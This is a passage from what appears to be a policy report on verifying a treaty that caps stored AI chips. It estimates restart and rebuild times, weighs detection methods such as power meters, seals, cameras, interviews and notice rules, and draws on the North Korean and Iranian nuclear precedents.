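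Some owners could avoid even these signs. If a hall uses 150 MW for permitted work and the owner switches off those servers as the stored chips start, its total power draw hardly changes. A restart could also go unnoticed at a much larger site. An extra 100 MW at a campus that already draws 1,000 MW is a 10% increase, well within the error of estimates based on cooling equipment.

A restart is much easier to detect in a sealed hall with its own meter, because the hall's normal load is close to zero and any jump is suspicious. Wasil and colleagues describe getting the data through espionage against the grid operator or from devices that measure the flow of power directly. With the utility's cooperation, the parties could know about a restart within a day. On-site generators would not show up in the utility's records, but they would be visible and give off heat.

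The parties could increase the warning time by removing the transformers from sealed halls. An ordinary owner would then wait more than two years for new ones. A government could probably replace them much faster by taking transformers from other closed sites, so the measure would work only if the parties controlled the transformers at those sites too.

### How many people a restart takes

Workers are a separate indicator because they can reveal what a building is for, which is often unclear from images. No published source says how many workers are needed to restart a stockpile, so the numbers here are rough estimates.

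Construction needs the most people. Epoch AI's cost model includes $12 billion per gigawatt of computing power for the building, land and utility works, or $1.8 billion for a hall that supplies 150 MW to H100s. If a quarter of this pays for labour on the site and a worker costs $150,000 a year, the hall takes 3,000 worker-years, or an average of 1,500 people for two years. This is consistent with the thousands who worked at Abilene, a much larger site.

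Filling a finished hall with racks takes far fewer workers than building it. If each rack needs 40 hours of work and a shift lasts ten hours, about 100 people could install 24 racks a day.

| Task | People | Main trades | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a hall over two years | 1,500 on average | Earthmovers, concrete and steel workers, electricians, pipefitters | Epoch AI's costs, with assumed labour share and wages |
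| Fill a ready hall | 100–200 | Rack installers, pipefitters, network technicians | Assumed 40 hours per rack; upper figure adds a crew for repairs and network parts |
| Restart a stock sealed in place | 30–100 | Electricians, cooling engineers, network technicians | Assumed |
| Run a large training job | 30–150 | Repair technicians, network and software engineers, AI researchers | Assumed |

A training job needs repair staff for as long as it runs. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted every half hour. Software can restart the job after most interruptions, but technicians still have to reseat loose transceivers and clean the optical fibres. If 50 machines a day need two hours of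 work each, ten technicians on ten-hour shifts could keep up.

The researchers and software engineers are harder to replace. Few people have run training on tens of thousands of chips, and most have worked for a small number of companies. Other states could know many of their names in advance.

### What workers' movements could reveal

Hiring for construction starts early and is hard to hide. Contractors advertise for electricians, rent housing or put up temporary camps, and fill hotels and car parks. But in a boom the same things happen around every lawful site, and outsiders often don't know who will use a data centre even after it opens. A car park that suddenly fills up would be more informative at a sealed hall than at a busy campus.

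Technicians leave fewer traces. They might cancel leave, travel to the same town at short notice or stop answering calls. Other states would usually learn of these signs only from an informant or intercepted messages, and each sign has many innocent causes, such as a power failure at a permitted site.

Recalling researchers would be a stronger sign, because a restart has little purpose without them. An inspectorate could keep a register of people who had worked on frontier training and check periodically where they were employed. It would need an explanation if twenty of them left their jobs within a month and nobody could say where they had gone. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it.

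### Whistleblowers and interviews

Governments could make it easier for workers to report a breach by offering anonymous channels, legal protection, money and help with moving abroad. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people reported misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016, and they later received $83 million in total. If a state broke an AI agreement, there would be no fine to share, so the parties would have to fund the rewards themselves.

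The chance that someone reports depends heavily on how many people know. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, this gives 95% for 3,000 people, 18% for 200 and 5% for 50.

The first of these figures is misleading for construction, because an electrician who believes the hall is for lawful work has nothing to report. The relevant group is the people who know about the stored chips, who might number 50 even on a site with thousands of workers. Their decisions are also not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and all of them would fear the same punishment. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

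A state could also stop its workers from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees don't have to contact inspectors first. Inspectors could ask several technicians the same questions, compare their answers, and ask to see anyone who failed to appear. However, trained accomplices may lie well. If inspectors hold interviews every 30 days, the chance that one falls within a 7-day restart is only 23%. Interviews are more likely to detect the weeks of planning and practice beforehand.

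### How secrecy would reduce these signs

Military staff would be the obvious choice for a secret restart. They live on bases, routinely move at short notice, and face severe penalties for talking. An army engineering unit could supply electricians and pipefitters without advertising jobs. It would be less likely to have people who can manage a large AI training run, so the state would still have to bring in some civilians.

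AI could reduce that number. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already attributed a substantial fraction of their code to AI. The MIRI draft would let existing models keep running, so a state could use them to write training software, find faults and plan repairs. People would still have to do physical work such as reseating transceivers, but a few dozen technicians with good instructions might do work that once needed experienced engineers.

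Restarting a stockpile sealed in place would take the smallest plausible crew, perhaps 30 technicians and 30 people to run the training. All of them would be screened, and many would already work at the site. With so few people and no unusual travel, other states would rely mainly on an informant for warning.

### Lead and detection delay for each sign

The ranges below are for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The detection delays apply only if somebody notices the sign at all.

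| Sign | Lead before target capacity (days) | Detection delay (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer order or grid request | 88–1,112 | 30–365 | Fastest restart without a hall; 128-week wait plus 216 days to fill the hall; delay assumed |
| Earthworks for a new site | 233–946 | 10–165 | Colossus 2; slowest restart without a hall; short delay assumed, long one from Ajman |
| New chillers, substation or turbines complete | 27–216 | 7–250 | Time to fill and test a hall; short delay assumed, long one from the Memphis turbines |
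| Hiring for construction | 88–946 | 30–180 | Restart times without a hall; delay assumed |
| Technicians called in | 7–237 | 1–30 | Restart times with a hall; delay assumes monthly interviews |
| Researchers recalled | 30–180 | 30–180 | Assumed |
| Jump in load or heat at a powered hall | 4–21 | 1–14 | Time for burn-in, software and job start; delay assumed |

An owner with no hall could produce all of these signs except the last, which would be hard to distinguish from the opening of the new site. An owner with a powered hall produces only the last three. Of those, only the jump in load can be detected without people talking or someone tracking their movements. If a utility reports the jump within a day and the other parties take three days to assess it, they have between 0 and 17 days of warning.

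## Seals, cameras and inspectors at the storage site

If the hall already has power, outsiders may notice nothing until its electricity use jumps. Seals, cameras and inspectors at the site can detect the restart earlier, when somebody first touches the racks. They shorten D, the detection delay, and sometimes A, the time other states need to believe what they have detected, but they don't slow the restart work itself.

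### What a seal can show

A seal doesn't keep anyone out, but it shows the next inspector whether somebody has got in. The simplest kind is an easily cut wire threaded through a door or lid, with both ends fixed in a small case that nobody can reopen without leaving marks. As the IAEA explains, an inspector who finds the seal intact knows that the material behind it is untouched. ESARDA (2008), a European association for safeguards research, notes that this reduces the need to repeat earlier measurements. With chips, an inspector who found an unbroken seal on a rack would not have to recount everything inside.

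Passive seals have no power supply and don't record when somebody opened them. Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* describes a device no larger than a coin that an inspector can come back to years later. The IAEA checked more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021. Inspectors can check the newer type at the site, but they have to cut off the older metal type and take it back to headquarters, where staff compare it with an earlier image. Nuclear Engineering International reports that this work occupies about two staff members and that their judgement is partly subjective.

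Electronic seals, also called active seals, record tampering, and some can report it remotely. Nuclear Engineering International describes an IAEA trial at the Mochovce nuclear power plant in Slovakia, where new monitors took pictures every five minutes and sent them by satellite once a day, together with data from electronic seals.

The detection delay follows from how each type is read. For a passive seal:

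D = time until the next visit + time to examine the seal

If inspectors come every 90 days and the examination takes a week, the value of D to plan for is 97 days, because the owner chooses when to break the seal and would do it just after a visit. For a break on a random date, D averages 52 days. The 97 days is longer than even the slowest estimate, 93 days, for restarting chips that have stayed in their data centre.

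Surprise visits would help a little. By the formula in Gan's model, random visits once a month on average would give a 21% chance of at least one visit during a 7-day restart. A 90% chance would require a visit every three days on average, and at that rate it would be about as practical to station inspectors at the site permanently.

For an electronic seal, the delay D is the reporting interval plus the time someone takes to read the report. Daily reports give a delay of about a day. Hourly messages, with an alarm after three missed messages, give a delay of about three hours.

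### Cameras, sensors, counts and resident inspectors

Cameras contribute mainly to A. A broken seal could mean that a cleaner caught the wire with a trolley or that fifty technicians have arrived, and inspectors can tell which from a picture within minutes. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals. Its newest cameras can run on batteries for extended periods. Owners of working data centres would object to cameras because of what they might reveal, but cameras would reveal less in a hall that is switched off.

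Power sensors inside the hall can be far more sensitive than a utility's meter. At 1.5 kW per chip, a rack of 64 H100s draws about 96 kW, while the lights, dehumidifiers and alarms of a sealed hall draw a small and fairly steady amount. A sensor on the hall's supply could detect the first of 1,560 racks to be switched on. It would give a later warning than a seal, because crews open racks before they switch them on, but the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

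Counting racks catches a different kind of cheating, in which the owner secretly removes chips from the store and runs them somewhere else. Inspectors can check a random sample of racks rather than count them all. The chance that the sample includes a missing or empty rack follows roughly the same formula as the chance that at least one worker reports a breach. A sample of 22 gives a 90% chance of detection if a tenth of the racks are gone, but the same chance requires a sample of about 210 if only 16 of 1,560 are gone. Those 16 racks would hold only about 1,000 chips, and an owner would need a hundred times as many to reach the target capacity.

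Resident inspectors can do all of this themselves and also ask questions. Keeping one on duty at all hours takes about five staff, allowing for leave.

| Method | Detection delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Passive seal, fixed visits every 90 days | Up to 97 days | Assumed interval and examination time |
| Passive seal read on site, surprise visits | 30 days on average | Assumed monthly rate |
| Electronic seal or camera, daily data | About 1 day | Mochovce trial |
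| Electronic seal, hourly messages | About 3 hours | Assumed |
| Power sensor | 1 hour to 1 day after the first rack starts | Assumed |
| Sample count | Up to the time between counts | Follows from the schedule |
| Resident inspectors | Same day | North Korea, December 2002 |

If data arrive daily and assessment takes three days, a 7-day restart leaves 3 days of warning. A 30-day restart from a warehouse leaves 26 days, if the seals break on the first day. Passive seals alone would give no reliable warning in either case. They suit slow restarts, and they are a cheap way to confirm over many years that nothing has left the store.

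### False alarms and lost connections

The earlier example used a 1% chance that somebody breaks a seal by accident in an ordinary year, which is reasonable for a site with a single seal. If each of 1,560 racks has its own seal with the same 1% chance, there will be about 16 false alarms a year.

The number of broken seals is much more informative than whether any are broken. An accident usually damages one or two, while a crew rushing to restart the chips would have to open hundreds of racks within days. Only a fire, a flood or something similar would break that many seals so quickly by chance, and inspectors could quickly confirm a fire or flood.

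Lost connections are a bigger problem, because inspectors in Vienna or Geneva can't tell a dead transmitter from a disconnected one. Suppose a site has 100 electronic seals that each send an hourly message, and 1% of messages go missing at random. The number of false alarms then depends heavily on the rule for raising an alarm.

| Alarm after | Approximate detection delay | False alarms per year |
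|---|---|---|
| 2 missed messages in a row | 2 hours | 88 |
| 3 missed messages in a row | 3 hours | 0.9 |
| 4 missed messages in a row | 4 hours | 0.01 |

These numbers are illustrative and too optimistic, since real failures come in clusters. A power cut or a storm can stop every seal from reporting for a day. Batteries and a second communication route would reduce such gaps. For the gaps that remain, the parties would need to agree on a procedure that requires the owner to explain each one within hours and admit an inspector if the connection stays down. Without such a procedure, people argue about what each outage means and eventually stop paying attention to outages.

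### Notice as built-in warning

Rules, like equipment, can provide warning. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips. The coalition's technical body would have to approve the transfer, and its inspectors could watch. An owner that moved chips in an emergency, for safety or security reasons, could report it afterwards. Each state would also update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days.

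Arms control has a close precedent. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and let states keep part of their allowance in "designated permanent storage sites". Article X required a continuous fence around each site with no more than three gates. A state had to give the other parties 42 days' notice before taking weapons out, and say how many, for how long, where they were going and why. It then had to return them within 42 days, unless they were away for an industrial rebuild. (Russia left the treaty in 2023 and NATO's members suspended it.)

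The treaty made one exception to the notice rule, which let a state remove up to a tenth of each category at a site or ten items, whichever was less, for maintenance. A chip agreement would need a similar allowance, and it should copy the fixed cap because a tenth of a stock of one million H100-equivalents would be the whole target capacity.

A state that obeyed a 42-day notice rule and then restarted its chips in 7 days would give 49 days of warning, just over the 45-day response time used in the earlier examples. A state that intends to cheat won't give notice, but the rule still helps because an unannounced move would be a clear breach, like a purchase outside the Iran deal's procurement channel.

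The MIRI rule covers only transfers, however, and a stock sealed in place can be restarted without being moved. To get notice of the fastest restarts, the parties would need a second rule that covers opening racks, reconnecting power and returning network parts.

How quickly inspectors can check an alarm depends on the access rules. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an example, that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If the flight and paperwork take another day, a team could be at the gate about a day and a half after the alarm. The 2015 Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to an undeclared site. That delay could be acceptable for nuclear material, which tends to leave traces, but chips that take 7 days to restart could be running for more than two weeks before inspectors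 got in.

### What a refusal reveals

Refusing to admit inspectors is itself evidence of a breakout. In the earlier example, a broken seal raised the chance of a breakout from 2% to 67%. If we assume that owners refuse entry in 90% of breakouts and 5% of accidents, a refusal raises that chance to 97%. Letting the inspectors in lowers it to about 18%, even before they have examined anything.

The result depends heavily on the 5%. Some governments routinely refuse access to protect secrets, to protest or to gain something in negotiations, so a refusal from one of them is much weaker evidence of breakout. A storage agreement could keep the figure low by making entry so routine that nobody has an ordinary reason to refuse.

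Silence is harder to interpret because it has more innocent causes, and the problem grows the longer it lasts. Inspectors call an unbroken record of where everything has been "continuity of knowledge". After a gap, they have to re-establish it by measuring and counting, if they can.

### North Korea, 2002–03

North Korea has restarted sealed equipment twice after sending inspectors away. Its Yongbyon site includes a small reactor that makes plutonium and a reprocessing plant that extracts it from used fuel. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze both, and IAEA inspectors stayed at the site continuously to verify the freeze.

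The main record of how the freeze ended is the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), written while the last two inspectors were waiting to leave. The dates of later diplomatic events come mostly from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, which gives a date for when the first seals were cut that is one day later than the report's.

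| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will lift the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | 0 |
| 21–24 December | It cuts or removes the seals and blocks the cameras, starting at the reactor | 9–12 |
| 31 December | The last inspectors leave | 19 |
| 6 January 2003 | The IAEA's Board of Governors demands cooperation | 25 |
| 10 January | North Korea declares that it will leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day | 29 |
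| 5 February | It says that its nuclear facilities have restarted | 55 |
| 12 February | The Board refers the matter to the UN Security Council | 62 |
| 27 February | The United States confirms that the reactor is running | 77 |
| 9 April | The Security Council expresses "concern" | 118 |

Detection worked in North Korea. The first sign was a letter, and inspectors reported the first broken seals on the day they were broken. According to the IAEA, they watched the North Koreans switch off the inspectors' equipment. North Korea also told them that the reactor would restart in one to two months, and roughly kept to that schedule.

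After the inspectors left, other states knew much less. North Korea's statement of 5 February, reported in CBS News' *North Korea Reactivates Nuke Plant*, may or may not have been true. On 26 February, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, was still praising the country for keeping the reactor idle. His department confirmed the restart the next day. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Restarts Reactor At Nuclear Plant* (2003) reports that a spokesman said either the reactor had not been running when Powell spoke or nobody had known it was. The IAEA said that it could not confirm the restart without inspectors on the ground. Commercial satellite images then showed a steam plume, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003).

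Other states had 11 weeks between the first letter and the confirmed restart but didn't stop it. An American-led consortium had already suspended oil deliveries in response to reports of a secret enrichment programme, and North Korea gave the suspension as its reason for lifting the freeze. Washington refused direct talks and tried to organise international pressure. The Security Council's first statement came 41 days after the confirmation, which bears out Cochran's doubts about how fast the agency and the Council can act. North Korea said that by the end of June it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 used fuel rods that had been under seal in the cooling pond until 22 December.

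The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal also failed. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it with one day left, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011). Ten years later, it claimed to need only the remaining day. A storage agreement should state that a suspended notice period starts again from the beginning.

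### Disablement and the cooling tower, 2007–13

A second agreement was meant to make a restart slower. North Korea shut the site down again in July 2007, and a few months later its workers began to disable it under American supervision. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited in February 2008 and wrote the technical appendix to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). By North Korea's count, workers had completed ten of the twelve disabling steps. They had cut pipes, taken out furnaces and lathes, and removed the machinery that moved fuel into the reprocessing plant.

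Nearly all of this equipment went into storage at the site. Hecker concluded that North Korea had kept the option to restart and could reverse every step. He estimated that a full restart would take 6 to 12 months, or 12 to 18 if the remaining work on the fuel was finished.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | North Korea demolishes the reactor's cooling tower |
| Mid-August 2008 | It stops the disablement work in a dispute over inspections |
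| 24 September 2008 | At its request, the IAEA takes the last seals and cameras off the reprocessing plant |
| 13 October 2008 | It lets the inspectors back in |
| 14–16 April 2009 | It ends cooperation, and the inspectors remove their seals and leave |
| 25 April 2009 | It says that reprocessing has begun |
| 2 April 2013 | It announces that it will restart the reactor |
| Late August 2013 | Steam and warm water show that the reactor is probably running |

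North Korea's reversal in September 2008 turned out to be a bargaining move, although it looked like a breakout. North Korea had taken equipment out of storage and, according to the IAEA (2008), said it would put nuclear material into the plant within a week. *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* (Crail, 2008) reports that Russia planned to suspend some of its energy aid and that South Korea hinted at doing the same. The United States negotiated instead, and on 11 October it took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, as North Korea had wanted. Two days later the inspectors had access again, and the IAEA could put its seals and cameras back. An observer who treated the broken seals as near-proof of breakout would have been wrong in 2008, although a breakout did follow the next time.

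In April 2009, North Korea announced that it was reprocessing again ten days after the inspectors removed their seals. Hecker had estimated in September 2008 that the plant would need "a month or so" to restart once its equipment was back in place. The IAEA couldn't verify North Korea's claim, and the workers may have had a head start from the previous autumn. But removing parts evidently adds little time if they stay in a storeroom next door. The chip estimates suggest the same for a stripped stockpile whose owner keeps the parts.

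The cooling tower is the more interesting test because North Korea destroyed it, in front of television cameras. The reactor then stayed off for more than five years, though most of that delay was probably by choice rather than because of the demolition. *Technical Assessment of DPRK nuclear program and prospects* (Hecker, 2008), a set of slides from that December, estimates that the reactor could have been restarted "within weeks" with the fuel still in it and no tower. Adding 2,000 fresh fuel rods and rebuilding the tower would have taken about three months, and a full load of fuel 6 to 12 months.

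When North Korea decided to restart the reactor, it didn't rebuild the cooling tower. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2013) describes new trenches near the reactor, seen in satellite images from March to June 2013 and apparently dug for a different cooling system. The reactor seems to have started about five months after North Korea announced the restart and about six months after the first digging. So the tower's destruction can account for at most six months of the delay, and the other four and a half years had other causes.

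The same report, dated 28 August 2013, stated that the IAEA could not determine when the reactor might start. The reactor was probably starting that week. Analysts later worked out the date from steam and hot water, as 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014) describes. Two years later, the IAEA still would not confirm that the reactor was operating, because the agency had no access (*Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2015).

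Satellites were worse at detecting equipment installed inside an existing building. After the inspectors left in April 2009, North Korea fitted out one building of its fuel plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It showed them to Hecker and other visitors in November 2010, nearly 19 months later. The IAEA's 2011 report relies on the visitors' description because the agency could not check it. This may be the best precedent for a hidden data hall, because the important work all happened indoors on a site that analysts were already watching.

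### Iran's stored centrifuges, 2015–26

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal created something close to a sealed stockpile of machines. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and agreed to keep 6,104 in place. The other 13,000 or so went into storage at Natanz, its main enrichment site, under continuous IAEA monitoring, and Iran could take them out only to replace broken machines. The deal also provided for electronic seals that transmitted their status to inspectors. Of the 6,104 centrifuges left in place, 1,044 were at Fordow, an underground site where Iran agreed not to enrich uranium for 15 years.

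| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirms that the surplus machines are in storage |
| 8 May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal |
| July 2019 | Iran begins to exceed the deal's limits |
| 5 November 2019 | Iran announces that it will use the Fordow centrifuges |
| 9 November 2019 | They are enriching uranium |
| 2 December 2020 | Iran tells the IAEA that it will install three more groups of IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz |
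| 30 January 2021 | The first group, 174 machines, starts work |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran stops giving the IAEA its camera recordings |
| June 2022 | Iran removes 27 cameras |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb the main sites, and inspectors lose access |

The centrifuges that had stayed in place at Fordow took 4 days from announcement to operation. The IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz took 59 days. These probably came from storage, since Iran had stored about 1,000 of this advanced type under the deal. The two cases correspond loosely to chips sealed in place, with an estimated restart time of 7–72 days, and chips in a warehouse with a hall ready, with an estimate of 30–237 days. Centrifuges and AI racks are very different machines, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the low estimates for chips are not absurd.

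Other states responded slowly and mostly with economic measures. The United States ended a sanctions waiver that covered work at Fordow. Britain, France and Germany began the deal's formal dispute procedure in January 2020, 66 days after enrichment resumed at Fordow. Talks on restoring the deal started in April 2021 and failed. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, more than six years after the first breach and three months after the bombing.

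Iran cut back the IAEA's monitoring in stages. From February 2021 the cameras continued recording, but Iran kept the footage and promised to hand it over if sanctions were lifted. Such footage can help inspectors reconstruct events later, but it gives no warning. In June 2022, Iran began removing 27 of the cameras as the IAEA's Board voted to censure the country. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that unless the cameras were back within three to four weeks, inspectors would no longer be able to reconstruct what had happened, including how many new centrifuges Iran had made.

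Military action then ended most of the remaining monitoring. At the end of 2026, the IAEA still had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025. Some were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

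An enrichment plant at Isfahan is a particular worry. Iran declared it in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. The refusal has lasted 17 months. It is hard to say how much of it reflects a plan to build weapons and how much a fear of revealing targets.

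### What carries over to chips

The table lists the dated restarts. The first sign of each was the state's own announcement, except at Yongbyon in 2013, where the first sign was digging.

| Equipment | Condition beforehand | First sign to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reactor, 2002–03 | Sealed in place for eight years | 77 days |
| Yongbyon reprocessing plant, 2009 | Some parts removed and stored at the site | 11 days, by North Korea's account |
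| Yongbyon reactor, 2013 | Cooling tower destroyed | About 6 months |
| Fordow centrifuges, 2019 | In place, without uranium | 4 days |
| Natanz IR-2m centrifuges, 2020–21 | Probably stored at the site | 59 days |

None of these cases shows how well seals and cameras would detect a secret restart of declared equipment, because nobody seems to have attempted one while they were in place. The monitoring might have deterred it. The governments might also have had reasons to act openly, since both were using their programmes to pressure the United States and both would need months or more after a restart to produce a weapon.

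That last reason doesn't apply to chips. The Yongbyon reactor makes about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, and the fuel must then cool and be reprocessed. US officials quoted by PBS NewsHour in 2003 thought the first weapons might take about a year, so diplomats could miss the restart date and still have time to act. At the target capacity, chips could finish a training run at the MIRI draft's limit in just under three hours, and one a hundred times larger in about twelve days. An owner who could restart the chips in 7 days would gain little by announcing the restart and could lose a great deal.

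The product also differs, because plutonium stays in one place and inspectors can weigh it, while a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country before anyone reaches the site. Closing the hall a week late would stop further training but would not undo the training already done. The parties to a chip agreement therefore can't rely on the slow diplomacy of these cases, and would have to decide on their response before any seal is broken.

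After a gap in monitoring, chips would be easier to account for than centrifuges because they have serial numbers. Inspectors who returned after six months could recount the stock within weeks and find out whether any chips were missing. Grossi's inspectors have no comparable way to count the centrifuges that Iran made while the cameras were off. A recount would not show what the chips had computed during the gap, but tamper-resistant meters that kept recording could at least show whether they had been running.

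A smaller lesson that does carry over is that sealed equipment decays without maintenance. Yongbyon's officials told Hecker that they couldn't service equipment under seal, and that if this went on long enough they would lose the ability to restart. One building of the fuel plant decayed so badly during the 1994–2003 freeze that North Korea abandoned it. A rule against servicing sealed halls would let pumps seize and batteries die, which could add weeks to a restart without anyone removing a part. But owners who expected their chips back would object, and the Yongbyon reactor returned to service after eight years under seal, which suggests that neglect can't be relied on to delay a restart.

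Attacking the site can also destroy the monitoring that prompted the attack. The attacks of June 2025 damaged Iran's enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to verify the nuclear material that survived. If other states bombed a chip storage site to stop a restart, they would know from the inspectors' records how many chips had been there, but they might not learn how many the owner had removed beforehand.

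## Rebuilding after chips have been destroyed

A state that has shredded its AI chips has to make or buy new ones, and how long that takes depends mostly on how fast factories are producing them. In the last three months of 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 50,000 a day, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Destroying chips therefore causes little delay if the factories keep running, but could cause years of delay if they don't.

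### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies, dozens at a time on silicon discs called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC then joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging (TSMC's version is called CoWoS). Other companies mount the finished chips on boards and the boards in racks.

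| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Make the logic wafers | 12–16 weeks | Assumed |
| Make the memory, from blank wafer to finished stack | Over 26 weeks | Trade report on HBM4, the 2026 generation |
| Turn finished wafers into packaged, tested chips | 8–14 weeks, typically 10 | Epoch AI |
| Build boards and racks, and deliver them | 2–6 weeks | Assumed |

The memory figure comes from a trade report that Nenni reproduces in *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 production, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Epoch AI's ten-week figure for packaging starts from the day the wafer is complete, so it excludes the months the wafer spends in the factory.

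Factories make logic and memory in parallel, but memory takes longer. Memory takes 26 weeks and packaging another 8, so the first chips are ready after 34 weeks, or about eight months. If the memory is already stockpiled, the total depends on how long logic takes and falls to 22–26 weeks. A state that also had finished logic wafers would need only about 10 weeks.

Two industry estimates fit this pattern. In April 2025, the US government banned sales to China of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for that market. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Production Faces Challenges?* (2025) reports that Nvidia cancelled its orders and TSMC gave the production lines to other customers. When the ban ended that July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that making new H20s from scratch could take nine months, according to Dunya News. But in March 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts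 H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) gave only about three months for resuming production of the H200, a faster chip. The H200 estimate is probably shorter because wafers and memory for that chip were already available.

### Factories running, idle or dismantled

The time until the last rack arrives is:

replacement time = time until the first racks arrive + capacity needed / daily output

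Nvidia's chips accounted for 2.96 million of the H100-equivalents shipped in late 2025, or about 32,000 a day. The low estimates below assume the state gets all of this output, and the high estimates assume it gets a tenth.

| Factories | First racks arrive (days) | 100,000 H100-equivalents (days) | 1 million (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 3–21 | 6–52 | 34–332 |
| Idle but intact | 104–316 | 107–347 | 135–627 |
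| Tools destroyed | 836–1,229 | 839–1,260 | 867–1,540 |

If factories are running, the state takes racks already coming off the line, and the 3–21 days are an assumed delivery time. For idle factories, the table adds 2–6 weeks for boards, racks and delivery to the industry's figures of three and nine months.

The table's estimate for factories whose tools have been destroyed applies only if the buildings and the toolmakers survive. New tools take 12–18 months to arrive, according to SoftwareSeni's *TSMC CoWoS Packaging the Silent Bottleneck in the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which is a weak source because it is a company blog. Installing and testing the tools adds an assumed 6–12 months, and making the first chips adds the full nine months. If the toolmakers were gone too, Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more would be a better guide.

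When factories are running, a million H100-equivalents take ten times as long to make as 100,000. The size of the target affects the rebuilding time much less once the tools are gone, because the state then spends most of that time waiting for the first chip.

The estimates for idle factories are probably too short for a long agreement. TSMC's staff and tools kept working throughout the H20 ban, but a factory that had been closed for five years would have to rehire people and retest every machine. The estimates for running factories may be too long, because output has been growing since 2025.

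After its chips are shredded, the owner may still have the halls, power connections, cooling equipment and network cables, along with the engineers and the design files. It could maintain the hall and train its crew while factories made the replacement chips. When the racks arrived, it would only have to install and test them, as with a warehoused stock that has a hall ready. The owner could also build newer chips instead of the same ones. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from a US think tank, calculates that the memory used in an H200 would support 1.7 times as much computing power in the newer B200.

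### The H200 restart

Nvidia's return to H200 production in early 2026 is a check on these numbers. The H200 is an H100 with nearly twice the memory, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent. President Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, and Nvidia asked TSMC to make more of the chips. According to IFP, Nvidia had about 250,000 new ones by early March, made since early January. At that pace, roughly 4,200 a day, 100,000 chips would take 24 days and a million would take eight months.

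This looks much faster than the table allows for idle factories because Nvidia already had production under way. Turning a finished wafer into a finished chip typically takes ten weeks. At that pace, a chip finished on 5 March came from a wafer that was complete by about 25 December. Its memory would have entered production around July 2025, five months before Trump's decision. Nvidia could also divert memory from the B200, which uses the same stacks. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia asks TSMC to expand H200 production amid strong demand in China* (2025) reported that the extra production would begin only in the second half of 2026, which suggests that the early chips came largely from material already in production.

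The restart therefore mostly shows how quickly a company can finish and redirect work in progress. A state starting with blank wafers would probably need closer to nine months.

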